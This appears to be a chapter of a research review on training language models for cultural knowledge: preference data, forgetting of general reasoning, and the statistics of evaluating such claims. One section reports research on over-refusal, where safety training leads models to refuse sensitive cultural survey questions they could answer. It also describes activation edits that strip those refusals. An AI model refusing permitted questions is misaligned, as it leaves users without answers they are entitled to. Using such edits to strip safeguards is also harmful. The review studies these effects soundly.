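Survey training teaches a model which option to choose, but most people who ask a model about a culture want a written answer, such as advice on what to say to a host. Surveys don't contain these answers. A developer can ask people from the culture to rate written answers, then train a model to favour the kind they rated highly. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers judged about 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions specific to Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

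### From ratings to training pairs

Nine models wrote the answers, so each question had about nine. Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer to each question, as the preferred one, with the lowest-rated. One pair per question gives at most 3,490 pairs across the three cultures. DITTO, the method in the Arab experiment, doesn't need these ratings.

They trained all the weights of each model, not just an adapter, on one language at a time. Besides DPO, they tried two related methods. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad, not pairs. SimPO uses pairs, like DPO, but has no reference copy of the model.

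Besides handling culture better, the best of nine answers is probably also clearer and more complete than the worst, and the training rewards that too. Other work besides *CARE* has this problem. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* examined reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, and found that they relied mostly on surface features when judging cultural answers. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), the preferences that made a culture distinctive often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation, and less often disagreements about facts.

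### Which models gained

Training on native speakers' judgments improved several models more than training on larger sets of general preference data did. But Guo and colleagues found that models that already did well on a culture gained more than weak ones, which gained little, so the training widened the gaps between models from different regions.

In their Japanese results, further pre-training on Japanese text added between 1 and 3 points on a ten-point scale, while preference training added 0.2 to 0.4. A few thousand judgments seem to improve how a model uses what it learned about Japan in pre-training, but they are a poor substitute for that pre-training.

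The evidence on transfer between cultures is more limited. Guo and colleagues compared native, foreign and mixed preference data, and one average rose from 4.69 to 4.87. The paper's introduction and results section describe this comparison differently, so it is hard to tell which data produced the gain, which is small in any case. To check for side effects outside culture, they ran general benchmarks on only one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B.

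A later paper, *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026), compared the Arabic part of *CARE* with its own dataset, ArabPref. ArabPref covers 22 Arab countries and has 15,530 pairs in English and the same number in Arabic. Each pair contrasts a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the pairs from sources such as travel blogs and embassy advice, and native speakers checked the test items.

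The table shows the results in Arabic after DPO. GPT-4o rated how culturally appropriate the written answers were, from 1 to 5, and the last three columns give accuracy on 992 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Rating, start | *CARE* pairs | ArabPref pairs | Accuracy, start | *CARE* pairs | ArabPref pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.13 | 3.24 | 3.49 | not given | not given | not given |
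| Jais-adapted-7B | 3.40 | 3.36 | 4.24 | 39.4% | 45.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.89 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 58.0% |

With the *CARE* pairs, Qwen had the highest starting rating and gained the most, as Guo and colleagues would predict. With ArabPref the order flipped, and Qwen gained the least. On multiple choice, the *CARE* pairs helped Jais, which started far behind, and did nothing for Qwen. A strong start therefore does not guarantee a large gain. (Jais's own starting point is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives its Arabic accuracy as 49.2%, and that ten-point discrepancy is larger than any gain in the table.)

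The ratings may also measure something broader than culture. GPT-4o scored each answer separately for general quality, and those scores closely tracked the cultural ones. In English, the *CARE* pairs raised Qwen's cultural rating by 0.87 and its general rating by 0.97. If the training had mainly taught Arab customs, the cultural rating should have risen more than the general one.

Liang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on PALM, a set of Arabic instructions and answers with cultural content. This lowered multiple-choice accuracy for both models in both languages, by 0.3 to 9.2 points, whereas DPO and KTO usually raised it. All these models were trained on data from many Arab countries at once, so the results can't show whether Tunisian pairs improve performance for Tunisia more than Omani pairs do.

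### Japanese morality in two languages

An older experiment does separate one culture's judgments from another's. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) asked whether training Japanese models on English preference data makes them less aligned with Japanese moral views. The study used two matching datasets of short sentences marked as morally wrong or not wrong. Japanese crowd workers wrote and marked one, and English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote and marked the other. In the Japanese set, for example, "I'm addicted to gambling" is marked as wrong.

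Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 entries each. Across these sets, the culture of the judges and the language of the text vary independently. Jinnai then used DPO with a LoRA adapter to train three Japanese models, with the correct verdict as the preferred answer and the incorrect one as the dispreferred answer. The two answers in a pair differ only in the verdict, so neither is better written.

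The table gives accuracy on the Japanese test. The untrained models saw three examples in the prompt.

| Training data | CALM2-7B | llm-jp-13B | Swallow-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| Japanese judgments, in Japanese | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| Japanese judgments, in English | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 | 71.4 |
| English speakers' judgments, in Japanese | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 | 62.6 |
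| English speakers' judgments, in English | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 63.7 |

On average, Japanese speakers' judgments beat English speakers' judgments by 11.3 points, while Japanese text beat English text by only 2.4. Japanese speakers' judgments translated into English also did better than English speakers' judgments translated into Japanese in all three models, though by less than a point in Swallow. Jinnai concludes that transfer between cultures may be harder than transfer between languages.

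Results from Liang and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained models on only the English or only the Arabic pairs in ArabPref, the English pairs improved answers in Arabic slightly more in all three models. By contrast, India's regional models were trained on foreign content in a local language and learned little about India.

Part of the advantage Jinnai found for Japanese judgments may come from how the datasets were made. The training and test sentences in each dataset come from the same source, and the Japanese and English-speaking workers came from different crowdsourcing platforms, a difference Jinnai acknowledges. A model trained on the Japanese set also learns what kinds of sentences those workers wrote and how readily they called something wrong.

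The English speakers' judgments, translated into Japanese, still raised the average on the Japanese test by 10.8 points, about two fifths of the gain from Japanese judgments. The two groups share many moral views, and the models also had to learn the task itself. Always giving the more common of the two possible verdicts would score at least 50%, so llm-jp's 42.9% suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

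Spillover in the other direction varied widely between models. On the English speakers' test, training on Japanese judgments in Japanese lowered CALM2's score from 75.4% to 46.6% but raised Swallow's from 58.9% to 78.8%. That was Swallow's best score on the test, 12.7 points higher than with English speakers' judgments. Jinnai suspects that Swallow, which is built on the mostly English Llama 2, carries feedback across languages more easily. CALM2's drop is harder to explain. Its score did not fall after training on the same judgments in English or on English speakers' judgments in Japanese, so neither the content of the judgments nor their language is enough to explain the drop alone.

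Jinnai also tried preference data that had nothing to do with morality. CALM2 wrote two answers to each of many real user prompts translated from English, and a reward model picked the better one. Only about 0.4% of that reward model's training messages were Japanese. DPO on these pairs raised CALM2's score on the Japanese moral test from 55.6% to 72.1%. On a Japanese chat benchmark, CALM2's general rating rose from 6.1 to 6.7 and its reasoning rating from 3.9 to 4.3. Its score on the English speakers' moral test fell from 75.4% to 61.2%, though Jinnai mistakenly writes in the conclusion that both moral scores improved.

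Those generic pairs could have taught CALM2 little about what Japanese people think of gambling, yet they produced a gain almost three quarters as large as the gain from 14,000 Japanese judgments. CALM2 probably already contained much of this information and needed training to use it in its answers.

### When preference training hides an answer

Preference training might suppress what a model knows as well as bring it out. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* that developers' ordinary preference training often does this on questions about the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the region. Twenty-nine of the questions were on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The fully trained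 models refused 23.9% of these sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

To find out what a model might have said, they looked at the moment when a refusal begins. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token, including the numbers on the survey scale. Zahraei and colleagues kept only those numbers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and took the average answer $\hat y=\sum_k k\,p_k$. They compared it with the country's survey average $y$:

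$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}.$$

If people in a country average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the hidden answer averages 2.4, the accuracy is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.80.

The models' hidden answers to the sensitive questions scored 0.718 on average, while their open answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models past the base stage. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed a reasonable answer but a gate added by safety training blocks it.

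The gap between refused and answered versions of the same question, on the same measure, is only 0.025, while reversing the order of the scale in one model changed a question's accuracy by 0.147 on average. The gap in average answers disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive set to 222 questions. The full distribution of the hidden answers was still closer to the human distribution, but that may be only because a model's probability is spread more evenly when it has not settled on one number, as answers are across a population.

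Zahraei and colleagues tested whether the hidden answers favoured the majority view of the country in the prompt over other countries' majority views, and found a weak signal or none in most models. In one example, a model refuses to say how far Egyptians consider terrorism justified, then gives the lowest score when asked about the average Egyptian. That score is almost exactly right, but a model could give it without knowing anything about Egypt. For national cultures, the veto is therefore better evidence that models withhold opinions than that they withhold knowledge about a particular country.

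### The case against DPO

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gate to DPO. They could compare training stages because the developers of OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 publish a copy of the model after each stage. This is how OLMo-3-32B handled the sensitive questions when asked to answer as a person from each country.

| Stage | Questions refused | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
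| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

DPO doubled the refusals without making the remaining answers worse, which fits withheld knowledge better than erased knowledge. But the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, added almost twice as many refusals as DPO. The base model's 20.5% refusal rate also complicates the explanation, although the paper notes that base models fail to answer harmless questions too, so these may not be refusals in the usual sense.

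The second piece of evidence comes from Tulu-3-8B's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. In the final version of Tulu, the researchers found a feature that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, fewer than 0.4% of the moderate ones and none of the harmless ones. When they set this feature to zero, the model's provisional numerical answer at layer 17 rose on the sensitive questions by an average of 0.29 points across 30 separately trained autoencoders. The rise was also 0.29 in the DPO version.

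The researchers take this to mean that the gate was in place by the DPO stage. They tested only the DPO and final versions, so they can't show that DPO installed it. That would require running the same test on the version before DPO and finding no effect. The average also hides a good deal of variation, since the effect was positive in 19 of 30 runs for the DPO version and 16 of 30 for the final one. The researchers stress that removing the feature never affected responses to harmless questions, but it couldn't have, because the feature was inactive on them. No comparable feature had a reliable effect in OLMo or Llama.

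Probes gave more mixed results. Zahraei and colleagues trained probes to predict how a country's answer to each question differs from the average. In early layers the probes explained 6–14% of that variation, but in the last layers they did worse than guessing the average. The researchers suggest that safety training reverses the cultural signal there. Overfitting could also make the probes do worse than the average, and every model they probed had already had safety training. They say that without a base model for comparison, the link to safety training "remains suggestive". They also concede that erasure would look like a reversed signal, so a gate and some erasure may coexist.

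Their best evidence for a gate comes from changing the activations while the model writes. In Tulu's DPO version, they took questions that the model answered for one country and refused for another. Copying activations from the answered case into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while the reverse swap produced a refusal in only 7. In another test, removing the activation direction associated with refusal at layer 17 eliminated every refusal, but removing random directions eliminated 88% of them. Refusals in this model seem so fragile that almost any disturbance can make it answer.

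GPT-5 shows that the trade-off is avoidable. It refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, and its accuracy on the sensitive questions was the highest of all 26 models. The models also got some questions wrong without refusing, especially those about gender equality. The researchers expect that only training data from the region would help with these errors.

### Adding knowledge or restoring access

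Training adds knowledge if the model can then give answers that no prompt could have drawn from it before, and restores access if it only makes the model use information already in its weights. The scores can look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a way to help the untrained model without giving it any information about the culture.

Changing the language of a prompt can bring out cultural knowledge that a model already has. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested models on taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", for example, the passenger should insist on paying. DeepSeek V3 behaved appropriately in 36.6% of the scenes that called for taarof when the prompts were in English and mentioned Iran, and in 68.6% when the same scenes were in Persian. The translation did not explain the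 custom, so the model must already have learned much of it.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 532 examples. On the 78 test scenes that called for taarof, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised its score from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to the 81.8% that native speakers scored on a sample of the scenes. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 59.0%. Putting twelve examples in the prompt raised it to 57.6%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model already had latent knowledge of taarof. This is weaker evidence than the result from translation, because twelve examples of declining an offer also teach the rule. Prompting in Persian alone raised Llama's score by 12.8 points, much less than DPO did, so DPO may have added knowledge as well as restoring access to what the model already knew.

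Llama also improved on scenes where taarof would be out of place, so it did not learn to refuse everything. With DPO, however, it got only two more of these 27 scenes right. The researchers did not test whether the trained model would wrongly apply taarof in other countries, for example when paying a taxi driver in Germany.

Prompting in a local language does not always help. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions when prompted in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. Asking how an average person in the country would respond worked better than asking the model to be that person, and it cut refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. Giving models time to reason can also help without supplying new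 facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly.

Liang and colleagues kept every combination of country and custom in their test out of the training data. For example, if Qwen trained on pairs about business dress in Yemen, no test question was about business dress in Yemen. Training on the ArabPref pairs still raised Qwen's accuracy in English from 63.3% to 67.0%. The pairs can't have supplied those answers directly, so Qwen either already knew them or inferred them from similar countries.

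On the whole, this evidence suggests that much of the gain comes from restored access to knowledge the model already had, particularly in models trained on a lot of text about the culture. Jinnai's results suggest that restored access may not explain all of the gain, since Japanese judgments beat translated English ones by almost 15 points with the same language, task and amount of data. That margin may reflect new knowledge, or Japanese examples may be better at bringing out existing knowledge of Japan.

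For a direct test, researchers could ask the model each question many times before preference training, in several languages and framings and with time to reason, and set aside the questions it never answered correctly. If training on native speakers' preferences then improved only its answers to the other questions, the training would have restored access to knowledge the model already had. Gains on the questions set aside would be evidence of new knowledge, provided that a model trained on another culture's preferences did not make the same gains.

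## General reasoning scores after cultural fine-tuning

Training a model on a country's customs or opinions may also change how well it does arithmetic or answers exam questions. Five studies tested such abilities before and after cultural training. Only the earliest ran these tests on separate models for each culture. The other four ran them on models trained on many cultures at once, so their results are at best a rough guide to the effect of training on one country's data.

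### CulturePark and the claim that culture helps reasoning

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cultural data can improve general reasoning. Its method turns survey answers into conversations. GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, an American, and a partner from another culture, such as Abdul, and the two discuss a survey question. Abdul is given the answer typical of his culture and told to defend it. GPT-4 then extracts his opinions from the conversation, and a filter removes near-duplicates and opinions that don't fit the survey answer. This process turned 4,100 survey answers into 41,000 training examples. The researchers used them to fine-tune eight copies of GPT-3.5, one each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish culture.

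To check for forgetting, the paper compares the eight models with the original GPT-3.5 on a sample of 100 questions from each of 21 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It reports that the trained models generally kept or improved their scores on most of the tasks, and infers that cultural fine-tuning "could improve general reasoning abilities". It shows the scores only in a chart, without exact figures for any of the eight models.

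Li and colleagues adjusted the number of passes through the data to get better performance, so the amount of training differed a lot between models. The Arabic model was trained on its 4,500 examples twelve times, and the Turkish model on its 5,500 only twice. In total, the Arabic model processed about five times as many examples. If cultural content improves reasoning, it should have gained more than the Turkish model, but Li and colleagues do not make that comparison.

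The study also has no control model trained on conversations about a topic other than culture. The training answers give reasons for an opinion, so they may have taught the models to explain themselves more. That could help on BIG-Bench Hard, where models tend to do better when they write out their reasoning. Conversations about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, might have had the same effect.

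### How much a score can move by chance

With 100 questions per task, many of the differences could be noise. If a model would get a share $p$ of all possible questions of some kind right, its score on a random sample of $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true score is 70%, its score on a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a score within 9 points of the true one.

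A before-and-after comparison on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, add nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the number of answers that go from wrong to right and $c$ the number that go from right to wrong. Then

$$\text{change}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose a task has 100 questions, and training corrects 12 wrong answers but makes 8 right answers wrong. The score rises by 4 points, but the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the rise could easily be chance. With 20 changed answers, the score on a single task would have to change by about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

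Eight models tested on 21 tasks give 168 comparisons. If training had no effect, about four of them would still show a gain of 9 points or more by chance. Small gains and losses would be equally common, and unchanged scores count as "kept", so a model would keep or improve its score on more than half of the tasks.

Averaging over all the tasks, 2,100 questions in total, lowers the standard error to about 1 point, assuming the same rate of changed answers. A model's overall score would therefore have to change by about 2 points to be distinguishable from noise. The eight averages are better evidence than gains on individual tasks, which mean little.

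Besides the sampling error that comes from the choice of test questions, scores can vary because training twice on the same data can produce different models. In the study by Adilazuarda and colleagues, two Llama adapters whose training data should have been identical differed by 6.4 points on MMLU. Testing one model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show the training method's average effect.

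### Later studies that reported no loss

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) trained one version of Llama-3-8B on data from 18 countries together. They wrote in the abstract that its general abilities did not suffer, but acknowledged some loss in mathematics in their analysis. Its MMLU score hardly changed (67.6 to 67.7), while its score on GSM8K, the English arithmetic problems from which MGSM was translated, fell from 79.3 to 77.9.

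In *CulFiT*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported gains after training that covered more than 100 countries. The model first answers a question about a culture, and a stronger model compares the answer with a reference and identifies which points are missing or wrong. The first model then learns to produce the reference answer from the question, its own first attempt and the criticism. A final round of DPO uses questions on which the model's answers still fell well short.

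The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning. CommonsenseQA tests knowledge of everyday facts, HellaSwag tests the ability to predict how a short scene continues, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 → 73.1 | 71.5 → 72.7 | 36.8 → 38.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.3 → 80.6 | 75.9 → 77.5 | 47.0 → 47.1 |

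If Feng and colleagues used the full public versions of these tests, which each have about 1,200 to 12,000 questions, Llama's gains are probably too large to be sampling error, but two of Qwen's three gains could be.

The researchers conclude that cultural training improves general reasoning. Llama's scores did rise, but the cultural content may not be the cause. The training also taught Llama to revise weak answers, using complete answers from a stronger model as targets, which is useful practice on any subject. Qwen started higher and gained less, as one would expect if the training mainly repaired general weaknesses. CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag also depend partly on culture, since both draw on ordinary life as English speakers describe it. The researchers tested their method without the criticisms or the multilingual data, removing one at a time, but only on cultural questions. A version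 trained on criticised answers about chemistry would have shown whether the cultural content contributed to Llama's gains.

The paper also reports that Llama's MMLU score rose from 49.6 to 50.1. The test used 150 questions chosen from culture-related subjects such as world religions and sociology, so the score doesn't measure general reasoning. The increase is also smaller than one additional correct answer would produce.

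*C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of the favourable results. The researchers looked for culturally specific topics in Wikipedia using a model that represents texts as points in a space, with similar meanings close together. Articles about mathematics are near each other whatever their language, while the Chinese idea of *jianghu*, a social world with its own moral code, stays among other Chinese topics. The researchers kept clusters in which more than 80% of the articles came from one language, and had a large Qwen model write 50,000 questions and answers about them. They then used these to train LoRA adapters for two smaller Qwen models.

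Qwen-2.5-7B gained 6 points on the harder version of *CulturalBench*, and Qwen3-32B gained 2.4. To check whether the training had reduced general ability, Zeng and colleagues used Global-MMLU-Lite, a shorter form of the multilingual test by Singh and colleagues. The smaller model's score rose from 54.28 to 54.56 and the larger one's from 69.27 to 69.61. They conclude that the training preserves general ability and slightly improves it.

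### Why "no loss" and "gain" are different claims

A study shows a gain only if it rules out a true change of zero or less. To show that there was no loss, researchers have to decide how big a loss would matter and then rule out any loss that big or bigger. A result can support only one of these claims, or neither.

Global-MMLU-Lite has 400 questions per language. If Zeng and colleagues used 15 languages, the test had 6,000 questions, and the smaller model's gain of 0.28 points is about 17 more correct answers. If one answer in ten changed after training, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the true change probably lies between a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 1.1. This would be fairly good evidence against a serious loss on this test, but not evidence of a gain.

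Even that is optimistic, because the 6,000 questions are translations of the same 400. If fine-tuning removes a fact from the model, the model may get the question wrong in every language. If the answers always changed together, the test would be only as informative as 400 questions. The standard error would then be 1.6 points and the range would run from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.4, so the result could not rule out a loss of 2 points. The true uncertainty is somewhere between this case and that of 6,000 independent questions.

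"No significant loss" on a small test is especially weak evidence that a model has kept its general reasoning ability. On one of the 100-question tasks in *CulturePark*, a drop of 8 points could be too small to distinguish from noise.

Annotators marked half of the questions in Global-MMLU-Lite as culturally sensitive. Cultural training might raise the score on those questions and lower it on the rest, but the paper gives only the average. Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on questions about random Wikipedia topics, which lowered its score on the harder *CulturalBench* questions by 1.3 points and on *BLEnD* by 1.5. They did not report that model's score on Global-MMLU-Lite. If it also stayed level, there would be no reason to credit cultural topics in particular with preserving general ability.

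### A loss in arithmetic

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) that cultural fine-tuning lowered general reasoning scores. The paper mainly examines how much cultural material each stage of training contains. The researchers used a language model to label 5.6 million examples by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. Based on these labels, 65% of the sampled web text for early training was cultural, compared with 12% of Dolci, a large set of instructions and answers, and less than 1% of a set for training step-by-step reasoning.

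They then tried to add culture back. They translated part of Dolci into 66 languages and trained a finished multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on only the roughly 475,000 translated examples labelled as cultural. With 3.35 billion weights, it is the smallest model in any of the five studies. In a separate experiment, they trained the unfinished base version of Tiny Aya on all 3.1 million translated examples, with and without cultural markers. The table gives the accuracy of all four models, averaged over languages.

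| Test | Tiny Aya Global | After cultural training | Base model, all data | Base model, all data with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| *BLEnD* (everyday life) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| MGSM (arithmetic) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (exam questions) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |

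Cultural training barely changed the scores on the cultural tests. The etiquette score rose by 0.2 points and the everyday life score fell by 0.8. The arithmetic score fell by 5 points and the exam question score by 1.6, while the stereotype score stayed the same.

The arithmetic loss is the most convincing. MGSM has the same 250 problems in eleven languages, and the score fell in every language, by between 0.4 points (Russian) and 9.2 points (Japanese). Because the problems are the same, these results are not independent, but scores also fell in a second training run. In that run, Sahu and colleagues used only the English cultural examples, repeating them to keep the number of training steps the same. The average fell by 7.3 points, with losses in ten of the eleven languages.

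Scores on exam questions changed less uniformly, falling in eleven languages and rising in four. The Chinese score fell by 9.3 points and the English score by 5.8, but the Swahili score rose by 4.3.

The choice of examples probably explains the arithmetic result. In the part of Dolci that the researchers labelled, 42% of the examples were mathematical, but only 3.4% of the mathematical examples counted as cultural. Keeping only the cultural examples therefore cuts the share of mathematics to about 12%. If the translated set had similar proportions, the model trained on much less mathematics than it would have with the full mixture.

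The cultural content may not have caused the drop, though. Tiny Aya Global was originally trained on a larger and more carefully chosen mix of data. The base model trained on all the translated examples scored only 55.1 on arithmetic, and Tiny Aya Global fell to the same score after cultural fine-tuning. Further training on any part of the translated set might have lowered its score as much. The study lacked a control to test this, such as a copy of Tiny Aya Global trained on 475,000 examples that either had no cultural content or were chosen at random.

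### Marking cultural examples instead of selecting them

Sahu and colleagues instead propose keeping the data mix the same and adding labels to it. For example, a training example that asks for advice on a wedding gift in Egypt would include markers for the place, the task and the kind of cultural knowledge involved, both after the request and before the answer. The researchers removed all the markers from half of the requests, and left out a random half of the remaining markers in each example, so the model learns to use the markers when they are there and to supply them itself when they are not. They hope this makes it easier for the model to draw on rare examples about Egypt without reducing the amount of mathematics in its training.

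Training with markers raised the etiquette score by 8 points, the stereotype score by 6 and the exam score by 2.3, compared with training on the same data without them. The arithmetic score stayed level, and the *BLEnD* score fell by 1 point. Because only the markers differed, this comparison is cleaner than the one for cultural training.

However, the etiquette gain depends on the prompt. The 8-point gain came from multilingual prompts that asked for an immediate answer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the markers lowered its score by about 4 points, in English and across languages. Cultural training, which appears not to help in the main table, raised the etiquette score slightly under all four ways of prompting, by up to 3.4 points.

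The experiment also does not show that markers would protect a finished model's reasoning scores, which is what a developer who already has a good general model would want to know. Sahu and colleagues used markers when training a base model, but did not try further training a finished model on marked data. The model with markers ended up level with the culturally trained Tiny Aya Global on arithmetic and almost 5 points below it on exam questions.

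### What protects general ability

The next table compares the four studies that tested models trained on many cultures at once. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Study and model | Cultural training | Arithmetic problems | Exam and commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | adapter, 62,000 examples | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | adapter, two stages of 1,000 steps | not tested | +1.2 to +3.0 |
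| Feng and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | adapter, two stages of 1,000 steps | not tested | +0.1 to +1.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | adapter, 50,000 examples | not tested | +0.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | adapter, 50,000 examples | not tested | +0.3 |
| Sahu and colleagues, Tiny Aya Global | 475,000 examples, seen twice | −5.0 | −1.6 |

Both studies that tested arithmetic problems found a drop in scores, and the two studies that reported the best results did not test them. The drop in Xu and colleagues' study is small enough to be chance, but it appeared with all three versions of their training data. A small disturbance to a model might lower arithmetic scores more than exam scores, because an arithmetic problem requires several correct steps in a row, while exam questions mostly test whether the model can recognise a fact. Programming also requires many correct steps, and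 programming performance fell sharply when Shaikh and colleagues trained a model on one author's writing.

The model whose general reasoning score fell the most also had by far the most training. If the cultural and general gradients conflict, each step adds to the harm, so fewer or smaller steps limit it. A low-rank adapter also limits how the weights can change. But this model was also the smallest, and its data came from a different source, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

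An unchanged general score may simply mean that the training changed the model very little. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support, although none of the training it studied was cultural. It compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from. Models given a small set of reasoning examples forgot little and also gained little, and larger models usually forgot less. A small change could also be the explanation for the model by Xu and colleagues, whose match with survey answers improved by only about one point on a scale of 100. It is a poor explanation for Qwen-2.5-7B in *C-Mining*, which gained 6 points on a cultural test.

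Mixing general examples into the cultural data is another safeguard. Let $g_T$ be the gradient for the cultural examples, $g_G$ the gradient for general ones and $\lambda$ the share of general examples in each training batch. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes the loss on general tasks by roughly

$$-\eta\left[(1-\lambda)\,g_T\cdot g_G+\lambda\,\lVert g_G\rVert^2\right].$$

The first part can increase the general loss, but the second always reduces it. Suppose the two gradients conflict, with $g_T\cdot g_G$ equal to minus a quarter of $\lVert g_G\rVert^2$. The two parts then cancel at $\lambda = 0.2$, when one example in five is general. If the conflict is stronger, it takes a larger share of general examples to offset the harm.

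Harmon and colleagues found, in results they call preliminary, that models trained on a broad mix of reasoning problems forgot less than models trained only on code. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably help. It also carries a risk that switching off an adapter does not, since one merged model often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer.

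### Gains and losses behind a stable average

A model's score can stay the same even if it has forgotten some answers and learned others. Harmon and colleagues point out that learning one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count changes question by question. They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, as the share that go from wrong to right. The average score changes by $BT-F$, which is zero both for a model with no changes of either kind and for one that loses 10% of questions and gains another 10%.

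Lucky guesses complicate the count. If a model guesses right before training and wrong afterwards, it hasn't forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. From the scores before and after training, $a_0$ and $a_1$, they estimate how much apparent forgetting comes from guessing:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

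The fraction is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second factor is the share of wrong answers afterwards. Suppose a score on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no answer goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. The formula gives 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, for guessing, which leaves 8%. (The paper puts the corrected figure at about 6%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

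When the researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained further on code, the average scores showed little forgetting, but a question-by-question count showed a moderate amount. The count can never be lower than the fall in the average, so the method itself partly explains the higher result. This makes the correction for guessing important, but that correction is incomplete. The models generated answers with some randomness, so even the same model would change some of its answers if tested twice. Testing the original model twice would show how many answers change this way.

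A model can go from a right answer to a wrong one without losing the knowledge behind it. Some of the models trained on code gave a number where the test expected a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can pick up such formatting failures. The same problem made some culture adapters' MMLU scores look disastrous.

For the model in *C-Mining* whose score rose from 54.28 to 54.56, the formula predicts that guessing alone would change about 7% of the answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. The real figures could be lower, since a lightly trained model would repeat many of its guesses, but both would still be far larger than the net gain of 0.28 points. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether the model retained its facts or lost some and gained others.

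*The Culture Funnel* breaks its scores down by language and provides some evidence of such an exchange. Adding markers left the average arithmetic score unchanged at 55.1, but the Spanish score fell by 12 points, or 30 problems out of 250, and the Chinese score rose by 8.8.

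## What cultural fine-tuning changes inside the model

If a model answers a question about Kenya correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, it may have lost the fact or only stopped using it. Researchers can't tell which from test scores, so some have compared models' activations before and after cultural training, and others have tested whether the cultural information in the activations affects the answers.

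### Counting the active neurons

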